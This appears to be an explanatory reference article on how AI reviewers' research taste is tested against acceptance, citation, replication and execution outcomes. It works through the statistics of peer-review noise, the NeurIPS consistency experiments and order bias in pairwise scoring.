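# Acceptance, citations, replication and executed results as tests of research taste in AI reviewers

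## What research taste is and how AI reviewers are tested for it

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out. Interest in whether AI systems have it is recent. These systems can now write code, run experiments and draft papers, but people still mostly choose the subject. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which the independent evaluator METR looked at AI agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on them to set research agendas or make budget decisions. An AI reviewer is a language model, or a system built on one, that scores, ranks or comments on research ideas or papers. To test its taste, researchers compare its verdicts with a target, which is an outcome they treat as the right answer.

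Several outcomes could be used to test an AI reviewer's research taste. For example, a group might test the idea of training a language model on easy documents first and hard ones later, see an improvement, and write a paper that a conference committee accepts. Over the next few years, a few hundred other papers might cite it. A second team might attempt a replication, which is a new study of the same claim with new data (a reproduction would only rerun the original analysis on the original data). An engineer might also build the method into a large training run and measure its effect, which gives an execution outcome.

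These four verdicts can disagree. The committee may have accepted the paper for its careful experiments and clear writing, and many of the citations may come from papers that cite the method as a baseline to beat. The replication may fail because the improvement depended on the original documents, and the engineer may find the gain too small to justify sorting the data. An AI reviewer that backed the idea would be right according to acceptance and citations but wrong according to the replication and the engineer's result. Kanke recounts a similar case with real ideas, in which experts in a blind comparison rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

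### Two definitions and the targets they lead to

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as a double skill: recognising which research ideas could have a lasting impact on science, and coming up with such ideas. They then turn impact into citations. If c₁(p) is the number of citations that a paper p gains in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on, its impact is the expected total over all years:

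I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

A model judges well if, given two papers from the same field and period, it usually picks the one with the larger I(p). Because I(p) is an endless sum that nobody can observe, in practice the labels come from the citations papers have collected so far. This approach rests on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Tong and colleagues treat citations as the record of such a verdict.

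*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark fixes the problem, so it tests only the last two skills. The model under test describes experiments, and a separate coding agent runs them. The benchmark measures taste by how little computing time the model needs to reach a given score. By this measure, a model that matches a human expert's score with half the computing time has twice the expert's taste.

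Both definitions sound reasonable, and each more or less settles the target in advance. If taste is foresight about impact and impact means citations, then a paper that hundreds of people cite and nobody can replicate was a good pick. If taste is efficient experimenting, a model can do brilliantly on a problem that nobody needed to solve, and Jaffe and Sherburn say openly that they do not measure the choice of problem. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, have a useful pair of terms for the difference: strategic taste is picking which mountain to climb, and tactical taste is choosing how to climb it. Citations bear mostly on the strategic kind, TasteVal on the tactical kind. (The *TastyBench* team used the speed at which papers gather citations as its own target, and suspected that this was a flawed one.)

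Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, judge work by the standing of the journal that published it, in four tiers. They object to using citations because citations take years to build up, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and aren't available when a reviewer has to decide. Using journal tiers fixes the timing problem but hardly the prestige one, since every article in a top journal gets the top label regardless of its merits. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, give models the literature up to the end of 2025 and measure how closely the models' proposals match what the same research communities published in 2026. A good idea that the community has not yet had would score badly, so they asked experts to rate the unmatched proposals blind, and the experts rated those the weakest.

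Whether AI has research taste yet depends on the target used to test it. On TasteVal, the best model beats the human experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers, and most models did no better than chance.

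### Four things a verdict might track

One difficulty is that "worth pursuing" combines several properties. Correctness is whether the claims are true or the method could establish them. Importance is how much the answer would matter. Feasibility is whether the available people and equipment could carry out the work. Later influence is whether others take up the work.

An experiment can be sound without answering its research question. In Kanke's study, the experiments that the small model GPT-6 Luna proposed passed a soundness check as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, so a reviewer that judged only correctness would have rated the two models equal. But reviewers could find an answer to the research question in only 38% of Luna's sound experiments, against 74% of Sol's.

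Some rating forms combine the properties and others try to separate them. Under the NeurIPS *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers rate "significance" partly by whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them, so they are partly predicting influence when they judge importance. The rubric for the AI judge in *TIGER* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, has separate scales for significance, feasibility and coherence, and includes a warning not to mistake a project's breadth or promotional wording for importance. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate correctness with SoundnessBench, in which an AI reviewer must judge whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals are viable before there are any results. They derived the labels from peer reviewers' assessments.

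The targets line up with the four properties roughly as follows.

| Target | Correctness | Importance | Feasibility | Later influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | In the reviewers' opinion | In the reviewers' opinion | Hardly, since the work is finished | As a forecast |
| Citations | Weakly | Through the attention of others | Hardly, since the work is finished | Directly |
| Replication | Directly | No | Partly, since a second team managed the study | No |
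| Execution outcome | Directly, on the chosen test | Only if the chosen test captures it | Directly | No |

Nobody can measure importance directly, so each target offers at best a proxy for it, either people's opinions or their attention.

### What an AI reviewer reads and returns

The tests differ in how much the model reads, from two abstracts to a whole paper with its code. Tong and colleagues give the model the titles and abstracts of two papers, and it answers A or B. Baig and colleagues give it two research proposals and ask which it prefers. In a variant of their test, the model reads one proposal at a time and scores it from 1 to 5. Kanke gives each model the full text of a recent paper, an image of every page and access to the code, and the model proposes five experiments with a forecast and a ranking.

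An abstract usually includes the result, so a model that picks the better of two abstracts is partly judging findings, which is easier than judging a plan. Gong and colleagues therefore reduce each article to a "research pitch" that keeps the question and the theoretical framing but omits the methods, results, authors and journal. The model then assigns the pitch to one of the four tiers.

Written comments are harder to mark than scores or rankings, but they can expose bad reasons. Baig and colleagues had models choose between proposals written for the same prompt and justify their choices. In 42% of the justifications, the models relied on how well a proposal answered the prompt, although the instructions had told them not to dwell on that.

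### Peer review at a large machine-learning conference

Acceptance labels come from peer review, and machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the review procedure at one of the largest. Authors submit up to nine pages without their names, and reviewers are also anonymous. Each reviewer rates quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, writes a first summary of the reviews. The authors reply, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, and the area chair makes the decision with a senior area chair. They do not simply average the scores, and a chair can overrule even unanimous reviewers, though this is rare.

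*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 valid submissions and accepted 5,290, or 24.52%. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and 5,355 acceptances. ICLR gives its acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions, but only 13,763 papers reached a decision, and it accepted 39% of those. Anyone testing an AI reviewer needs to know which rate applies, because a program that rejected every paper would be right 61% of the time on the decided papers.

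The labels also reflect the process that produced them. NeurIPS tells its area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't". In the middle of the ICLR 2026 discussions, someone exploited a software flaw and released the names of many authors and reviewers. The organisers reset the scores to what they were before the authors replied and brought in new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussions would have ended. AI also affects the labels, so an AI reviewer that agrees with a committee may, to some small extent, be agreeing with another AI. ICLR ran two detectors over all its reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written, and NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 in which reviewers could use an approved language model on some of their papers.

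### Turning verdicts into a score

Many tests present items in pairs, which avoids the base-rate problem. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the AI reviewer prefers the item that the target ranks higher, and random guessing scores 50%. However, a language model's answer can depend on which item comes first. Baig and colleagues saw preferences shift by up to 25 percentage points when they swapped the order. Order-swap scoring guards against this by asking about each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting the pair as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first item scores zero.

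In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) give a model a project's goal and findings and have it choose between the next step that the project's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They report three results separately: the share of pairs in which the model picks the authors' step in both orders (c), the share in which it picks the alternative in both (w), and the share in which its choice changes with the order (u). Order-swap scoring reports c, while averaging accuracy over the two orders, as Baig and colleagues do, gives c + u/2. If c = 60%, w = 20% and u = 20%, the same answers score 60% by the first method and 70% by the second, so figures from studies that use different methods can't be compared directly.

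Tong and colleagues pair papers with clearly different citation counts. Baig and colleagues keep only pairs that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Excluding close calls makes the test easier, but it also reduces label noise, the part of a target that would change if the same process ran again.

### Contamination and timing

A language model's training data may include the test papers or news about how they fared, a problem called contamination. This is a particular worry with citations, because highly cited papers are likely to be mentioned widely on the web. The usual defence is to test on recent work. Trehan and Chopra took papers from December 2025 to February 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of their models. Gong and colleagues used articles published after 30 June 2025, but concede that this can't guarantee the models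 haven't seen them when companies do not disclose their training data. Recent papers are also harder to use when the target is citations, because they have had little time to collect any. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them secret, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to inspect.

The timing of the judgement matters partly because of contamination. A retrospective test uses finished work whose outcome the testers already know, while a prospective test collects the judgement before the outcome exists. Jaffe and Sherburn class most earlier tests of research judgement as retrospective, including those of Tong and colleagues and the *TastyBench* team. They count TASTE as prospective, but note that its target is expert preference and that nobody ran the proposals.

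Kanke's study illustrates the full prospective version. Each model proposes five small experiments from a new paper, states in advance what result would count as a success, estimates the probability of that result and ranks the five by how much they deserve pursuing. A separate system then attempts all of them, including the ones ranked last, because otherwise nobody would learn whether the model had ranked its best idea at the bottom.

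Such tests are expensive, so they are small. Kanke's test covers 415 experiments from seven papers and TasteVal has eight tasks, while Tong and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs from existing records. But in a retrospective test, the AI reviewer reads text that researchers wrote after seeing their results, and what they learned shapes that text. Adding more pairs would not fix this, even if the test had no contamination.

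### From judging ideas to producing them

If these models were used outside tests, the choice of target would affect which ideas get attention. Baig and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts expert judgements well could replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other, and Gong and colleagues propose using their models to sort submissions.

Tong and colleagues also use their citation-trained judge to train a second model, which proposes ideas. The second model writes several follow-ups to a given paper, the judge compares each with all the others, and each idea is rewarded according to the share of comparisons it wins. If citations favour fashionable topics, the judge will reward those topics and the second model will learn to propose them. Tong and colleagues checked the resulting ideas with three other language models, and acknowledge that no one has yet tested the ideas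 by experiment.

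## What a noisy or biased target can and cannot show

A judge trained on citations learns whatever drives citations, and the quality of the work is only one of those things. The same goes for acceptance. It helps to write a target as a sum:

Y = Q + B + N

Y is the outcome that testers observe, such as a committee's average score or the logarithm of a citation count. Q is latent quality, the unobserved worth of the paper or idea. B is shared bias, meaning anything besides quality that would push the outcome the same way if the process ran again, such as a fashionable topic or a prestigious laboratory. N is noise, the part that would change on a rerun, for example because other reviewers got the paper. We assume the three parts are independent to keep the arithmetic simple. This is probably not quite true, because good laboratories also tend to be famous. Worked figures below without a named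 source are this reference's own calculations.

### Consistent but wrong

Suppose two committees judge the same papers without contact. They share Q and B, but each has its own N, so their scores correlate at

(Var Q + Var B) / (Var Q + Var B + Var N)

Statisticians call this ratio the reliability of the score. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a value of 0.586 for pairs of committees at NeurIPS 2021. This value measures the noise, but it can't separate Q from B because they enter the ratio only as a sum.

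Suppose two conferences both have a reliability of 0.59, so noise accounts for 41% of the variance in their scores. At the first, quality accounts for the other 59%. At the second, quality accounts for only 20%, and a shared bias toward fashionable work accounts for 39%. A perfect judge of quality would correlate with a committee's scores at 0.77 at the first conference (the square root of 0.59) but only 0.45 at the second. A program that detected only fashion would reach 0.62 there, higher than the perfect judge.

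Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, make the same point with an example of two committees that accept papers based on how many references they include. The committees would agree with each other, but their decisions would be worthless. Disagreement shows that at least one committee is wrong, but committees that agree may both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence add that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no one type of paper is rejected every time.

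AI reviewers can agree closely with one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI models and human experts judged the points raised in reviews of Nature-family papers. On whether a point was significant, pairs of models agreed at 0.83 to 0.88 on a scale that corrects for chance, while pairs of humans agreed at 0.44 and models agreed with humans at 0.43 to 0.55. These figures fit two explanations: the models may pick up something that individual experts miss, or they may share a bias.

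Shared bias is also easy to mistake for quality. Cortes and Lawrence split each review score from NeurIPS 2014 into a part common to all the paper's reviewers, an offset for harsh or generous reviewers, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and that paper. The common part had a variance of 1.28 and the remainder 1.27, so about half of the variance left after removing the offset came from individual reviewers' opinions. The common part, which they call objective quality, is Q + B in the notation above, so it would include enthusiasm for a fad if every reviewer shared it.

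It is also unsafe to estimate the noise from how much reviewers on a single committee differ. With those variances, two single reviews of a paper should correlate at 0.50, and the averages of two independent sets of three reviews at 0.75. The committees' averages correlated at only 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and move closer together. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as a match with 0.50, which is the predicted correlation for single reviews, not averages. Huang (2026) had a similar problem in *The Review Lottery* with a statistical model of ICLR scores, which counts agreement reached in discussion as paper quality. For committees of four, the model predicted a correlation of 0.67, but Beygelzimer and colleagues measured 0.586.

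### The accuracy ceiling

Noise also limits how often any AI reviewer can match a committee's decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, and accepted 22.7% on average. Give each paper a probability p, the share of committees that would accept it if the conference could rerun its review many times. The best possible predictor knows every p. It guesses "accept" when p is above one half and "reject" otherwise, so it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and its overall accuracy is

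A = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

The experiment puts limits on A, even though it doesn't reveal each paper's p. The best guess about a paper is wrong with probability m = min(p, 1 − p). Two independent committees disagree on a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2m(1 − m), so the average of 2m(1 − m) across papers is the disagreement rate, 0.23.

- Since m is never more than one half, 2m(1 − m) is at least m. The average of m is therefore at most 0.23, and A is at least 77%.
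- The average of m² is at least the square of the average of m. Writing M for the average of m, this means that M(1 − M) is at least 0.115. M is therefore at least 0.133, and A is at most 87%.

A is highest, at 87%, if every paper has either a 13% or an 87% chance of acceptance. It is lowest, at about 77%, if about 45% of papers have a 50% chance and the rest have no chance.

A program that rejects every paper scores 77.3%. If the ceiling is at the lower end of its range, knowing each paper's exact probability of acceptance, p, would not improve on that score. A second human committee does slightly worse, at 77.0%. These figures include 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews and are counted as agreements. Huang leaves these papers out and gets a disagreement rate of 26.6% and an acceptance rate of 26.2%. The ceiling then lies between about 74% and 84%, and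 rejecting everything scores 74%.

Plain accuracy is therefore a poor measure here, and studies use alternatives. The simplest is a balanced sample, with as many accepted papers as rejected ones, so that giving every paper the same verdict scores 50%. Balanced accuracy has a similar effect without discarding papers. It averages the share of accepted papers that the AI reviewer gets right and the share of rejected papers that it gets right. The second committee at NeurIPS 2021 accepted 49.4% of the papers that the first accepted and rejected 85.1% of those that the first rejected, so its balanced accuracy was 67%. A program that rejects every paper narrowly beat the committee on plain accuracy but scores only 50% on this measure.

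The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) applies to AI reviewers that return scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the acceptance rate, and AUC doesn't require a cut-off between accepting and rejecting.

None of these measures removes the noise. Balanced accuracy can reach only about 73% for the conference where plain accuracy can reach 87%, and about 85% for the one with all the coin flips. A good balanced score can also overstate how well a tool would work on real submissions. An AI reviewer that correctly classifies 70% of accepted papers and 70% of rejected ones scores 70% on a balanced sample. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, though, the committee would reject about six in ten of the papers the AI recommended.

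The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor has. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the lowest possible error for ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2023 at 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year, which would allow an accuracy of 90% or more. That estimate is for a predictor that has the reviewers' scores, which already reflect most of the luck in who reviewed the submission. Huang's formula for ICLR decisions also uses these scores and reaches an AUC of 0.933. An AI reviewer that is given only the submission has no information about who will review it, so the lower ceiling applies.

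Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, describe this lowest possible error as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. That seems wrong, or at least too generous to the committees, because the labels record only what committees decided. The figure is the chance that the best predictor disagrees with a committee, which could itself be mistaken. They also point out that if a model scores near or above the ceiling on accuracy, its developers may have trained it on the test data. An AI reviewer that read only the papers and matched 95% of NeurIPS 2021 decisions would be a strong candidate for such contamination.

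### How noise lowers correlations

Many studies report a correlation with reviewers' scores instead of an accuracy. Noise lowers correlations by a known factor:

r(X, observed) = r(X, true) × √reliability

Here X is the AI reviewer's score, and "true" means the target without its noise, Q + B. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of how safe streets look to people, uses this formula and calls the square root the noise ceiling. In that study, the ceiling rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

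The average scores of the two NeurIPS 2021 committees correlated at 0.586. A perfect measure of what the committees share would therefore correlate with either one's average score at only 0.77, the square root of 0.586. An AI reviewer that reached 0.60 would agree with a committee slightly better than a second committee does. Its estimated correlation with the shared part would be 0.78, which is 0.60 divided by 0.77. If testers averaged the scores of both committees, the 0.77 ceiling would rise to 0.86.

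Adding reviewers does not reduce B. At the second imaginary conference, which has a lot of shared bias, a perfect judge of quality would correlate with the shared part at only 0.58, however many committees the testers averaged.

### The winner's curse

Testers often take the most cited papers as their examples of good research. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, work out how far this overstates the papers' worth. They write a paper's citation score, for instance the logarithm of its citation count measured from the average, as

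C = T + (1 − q)Δ

T is latent value (the Q above), q is the rate at which people verify claims, and Δ is everything else that attracts citations, so the second term covers both bias and noise. T and Δ are assumed to be independent, normally distributed and zero on average.

For two such variables, the best prediction of T from C = c is c × Cov(T, C) / Var(C). Because C is T plus something independent of T, Cov(T, C) is simply Var(T). The multiplier is therefore Var(T) / Var(C), which is the square of ρ, the correlation between citations and value:

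E[T | C = c] = ρ²c

The remaining (1 − ρ²)c is inflation. If ρ is 0.5 and a paper's citation score is three standard deviations above average, which about one paper in 740 achieves, its expected value is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so 2.25 of its 3 points are inflation. Value has a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, so the paper is probably about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. That puts it in the top 7% of papers by value, compared with the top 0.14% by citations.

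You and colleagues show that the same formula holds for the most cited of any number of papers, so searching more papers doesn't remove the inflation. The size of the inflation depends on ρ, which nobody can measure directly. In their two hypothetical fields, ρ² is 0.44 and 0.012. The formula also assumes that hype is independent of quality, so if good papers attract more hype than bad ones, citations will track value better than it implies. But some inflation of this kind is likely whenever people pick the top of a noisy ranking, including when an AI reviewer picks the best of a thousand proposals.

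### Narrow ranges and easy pairs

The choice of papers can change a result as much as the quality of the AI reviewer can. Testing only on papers with similar scores, known as range restriction, shrinks the differences in score but not the noise, so the correlation falls.

Suppose reviewers' scores and later citations both follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.30 across all submissions, and a conference accepts the top quarter by score. Even if reviewers were equally good at judging strong and weak papers, the correlation would fall to 0.15 among the accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected ones, because each group covers only part of the range of scores. Cortes and Lawrence found correlations of 0.05 among the accepted papers of NeurIPS 2014 and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace, and concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.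 This range restriction would produce a fair part of that contrast, but it may not explain all of it, since 0.05 is still about two standard errors below 0.15.

Comparing only the best papers with the worst has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI reviewer's scores correlate with the target at 0.5, again with normal distributions.

| Pairs drawn from | Expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| All papers, at random | 67% |
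| Top quarter against bottom quarter | 84% |
| Top tenth against bottom tenth | 92% |

The AI reviewer is the same in all three rows. Choosing pairs with large gaps is called extreme-group sampling, and the citation pairs of Tong and colleagues are an example. The large gaps reduce label noise, but an editor or funder mostly needs help with close calls, and a reviewer that scores 92% on the easy pairs could still be very ordinary at those. Choosing extremes also selects papers with extreme bias, so a model that has learned the bias will also do better on the easier pairs.

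### What order-swap scores mean

Order-swap scoring changes what a given percentage means. Random guessing scores 25% if the guesser answers each order independently (½ × ½), but a guesser that picks a paper at random and keeps that choice when the order is swapped scores 50%.

The small models that Tong and colleagues tested before training show how much the order of the papers can affect scores. One model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing independently in each order. Following position could explain this score even if the model had no preference for less-cited papers. If its consistent answers were right about half the time, it must have changed its choice with the order in nearly 90% of pairs. After training it scored 61.9%, and much of that gain may have come from no longer following position. A larger model scored 50.2% before training,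 which looks like chance but is twice the score expected from independent guessing.

Models commonly follow position in other tasks too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models choose between summaries of the same news article. When the models had to pick one, between 24% and 53% of their verdicts changed with the order of the summaries, depending on the model and the prompt layout. In seven of eight settings, they favoured the summary next to the article. Zarei and colleagues suspect that models rely on position when the summaries are similar in quality. Letting the models answer "equal" and also prompting them to reflect cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%.

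If a model falls back on position when it doesn't know the answer, its order-swap score depends partly on how it guesses. Suppose three AI reviewers each know the answer to 40% of pairs. On the rest, the first picks a paper at random and keeps that choice when the order is swapped, the second guesses again after the swap, and the third always picks whichever paper comes first. Averaged over the two orders, all three are right 70% of the time. Under order-swap scoring, which requires the right answer in both orders, they get 70%, 55% and 40%.

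## Controlled experiments on peer review decisions

Whether a conference accepts a paper depends partly on which reviewers the paper gets. To measure how much, NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Comparing their decisions doesn't reveal any bias the committees share, so other experiments have shown reviewers the same paper with different information about its authors.

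### NeurIPS 2014

Cortes and Lawrence chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014 and had two committees review the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the necessary expertise. The area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but the reviewers did not. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Of the 170 papers, 166 completed the process.

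| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, roughly as people had expected. Lawrence had guessed 20%, Cortes 25%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. People reacted to the small overlap among accepted papers. Committee 2 accepted only 22 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, so about half of the conference's papers would have been different with different reviewers. Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% of them and share a quarter of their choices. The real committees did better than that, but not hugely. The estimate of one half is imprecise because it rests on so few accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%.

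To find out where the disagreement came from, they returned to the calibration model behind the variances given earlier, which they had fitted to about 6,000 review scores. For reviewer j and paper i, the score is

y(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + ε(i, j)

where f is the common part, b the reviewer's offset and ε the individual opinion. The model treats each part as a random draw from a normal distribution, so Cortes and Lawrence had to estimate only an average and three variances instead of a separate value for every paper and reviewer. The offset's variance was only 0.24, compared with about 1.3 for each of the other two parts.

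They then simulated a conference with these variances, three reviewers per paper and an acceptance rate of 23%. The second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first accepted. That is more than the half they saw in the experiment, but the difference is within the experiment's margin of error. The simulation also leaves out discussions between reviewers, authors and chairs, which could add randomness. Adding reviewers made the simulated committees more consistent, with diminishing returns.

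Reviewers in 2014 also marked each paper as either potentially having a major impact on part of the field or being incremental, a judgment closer to research taste than the overall score. The two committees' impact scores correlated at 0.27, compared with 0.55 for the overall scores. Some of the gap may come from the cruder scale, which had two options instead of ten. But even the committees' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.39, which Cortes and Lawrence attribute to some papers being clearer than others. If reviewers agree this little about which papers will matter, an acceptance decision is weak evidence that the work was worth pursuing.

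### NeurIPS 2021 and the effect of selectivity

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions, and this time they told neither the reviewers nor the chairs which papers were in it. Decisions differed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), whereas random choices at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%. They found no sign that the conference's growth had made decisions noisier.

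The two experiments are easy to misquote because the figure 50.6% appears in both with opposite meanings. In 2014, the committees made 87 acceptances between them, and the other committee also accepted the paper in 44 of those cases, so 50.6% is the share of acceptances on which the other committee agreed and 49.4% is the share on which it disagreed. In 2021, the committees made 401 acceptances, and the other committee rejected the paper in 203 of those cases, so 50.6% is the share on which it disagreed and 49.4% is the share on which it agreed. Cortes and Lawrence add to the confusion by using "accept precision" for both shares. Huang sets the two definitions side by side, and on either one the results of the two experiments are almost identical.

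Many of the 2021 disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might reasonably go the other way, and the disagreement rate drops to 16.0% if disagreements involving such decisions count as agreement. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in the remaining 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

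In some other disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. In a parallel survey, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

For 50 papers, the authors responded only to the committee that had given the higher scores. This may have affected the result a little by pushing the two decisions further apart.

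Beygelzimer and colleagues also used the chairs' markings to work out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that flip | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or spotlights | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
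| Also rejections marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or spotlights, with only three in common. They disagreed on just 5.8% of all papers at this level, but mainly because both turned down nearly everything. A more selective conference would therefore have made more arbitrary choices, while a less selective one would have been no better relative to chance. Using talks and spotlights as examples of the very best work is risky when testing AI reviewers, because they are the least repeatable labels the conference produces. One reason may be that chairs choose them partly for their interest to a broad audience, which is a more subjective judgement than a score.

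### Estimating a second committee for ICLR

Conferences rarely duplicate hundreds of reviews because it is a lot of work. Huang instead estimated the disagreement from ICLR's public records from 2017 to 2025, which cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews.

Huang first fits a statistical model in which each review reflects the paper's underlying quality plus the reviewer's noise, converted to a score on that year's scale. The share of variation that comes from the papers themselves ranged from 38% in 2021 to 58% in 2017. A second model, fitted to the real decisions, gives the probability of acceptance for a paper with a given average score and spread of scores. Huang then draws a plausible quality for each paper, generates two independent sets of reviews from it, and counts a set as an acceptance if the second model puts the probability at one half or more. The estimated disagreement rate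 is the share of papers that receive two different decisions, calculated over 1,000 rounds. It was between 20% and 25% in every year, using three reviewers per paper up to 2020 and four from 2021, as ICLR typically did.

The 2014 experiment is too small to test this method properly, because its margin of error, 19% to 33%, covers all of Huang's yearly estimates. The 2021 experiment is more useful. Excluding withdrawn papers, its committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers (margin of error 23.6% to 29.8%). Huang's model for ICLR 2021, adjusted to the same acceptance rate, gives 24.0% with three reviewers and 21.9% with four. Most NeurIPS papers seem to have had four reviewers that year, so the method probably understates the disagreement.

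One likely reason is that the model counts agreement reached in discussion as paper quality. Another is the fixed cut-off at one half, which removes chance from the area chair's decision. When Huang let the simulated chairs decide at random according to the predicted probabilities, the figure for four reviewers rose to 25.7%, which is within the margin.

Matching the experiment isn't very strong evidence for the model. Huang also tried a version in which the papers themselves accounted for only 20% of the variation in scores, and its result of 25.6% fits the experiment too. A version with 70% gave 11.5%, which doesn't fit. So the comparison can rule out reviewers who are much more reliable than the model assumes, but not ones who are much noisier.

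Huang's estimates do not clearly show that decisions became noisier as ICLR submissions rose about 24-fold. With withdrawn papers left out, the estimated disagreement for committees of two rises by 0.62 percentage points a year. But withdrawals also rose, reaching 25% of the total by 2025. Most of the withdrawn papers had low scores, and two committees would usually have agreed to reject them, so leaving them out raises the disagreement rate among the rest even if reviewers have not changed. When Huang includes them, the rise shrinks to 0.21 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

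The 2017 records contain no withdrawals, possibly because that year's dataset omits them. ICLR also changed its rating scale three times and moved from three reviews per paper to four. Nine yearly figures are too few to separate the effects of these changes from a change in the reviewers.

### Famous names

To detect a bias that committees share, experimenters have to vary something that should make no difference, such as the authors' names.

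Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran a controlled experiment at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into a group that saw the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and a group that did not (double-blind review). Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though some received only three reviews in total. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviews to measure a paper's quality, then estimated how the names changed the odds of a favourable single-blind review.

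Having a famous author, defined as someone with at least three earlier papers at the conference and 100 papers overall, multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable review by 1.63. Having an author from a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and having one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied them by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable review, a famous author or a top university would raise that chance to about 35%, and one of the four companies would raise it to 41%.

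These estimates may be too high. Scores from two double-blind reviewers of the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so they are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers, adjusting for these scores would remove only part of that difference, and the rest would be counted as an effect of the names. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names favored papers from top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in how much a paper interested them. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. The experiment also ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured effects on reviews, not final decisions.

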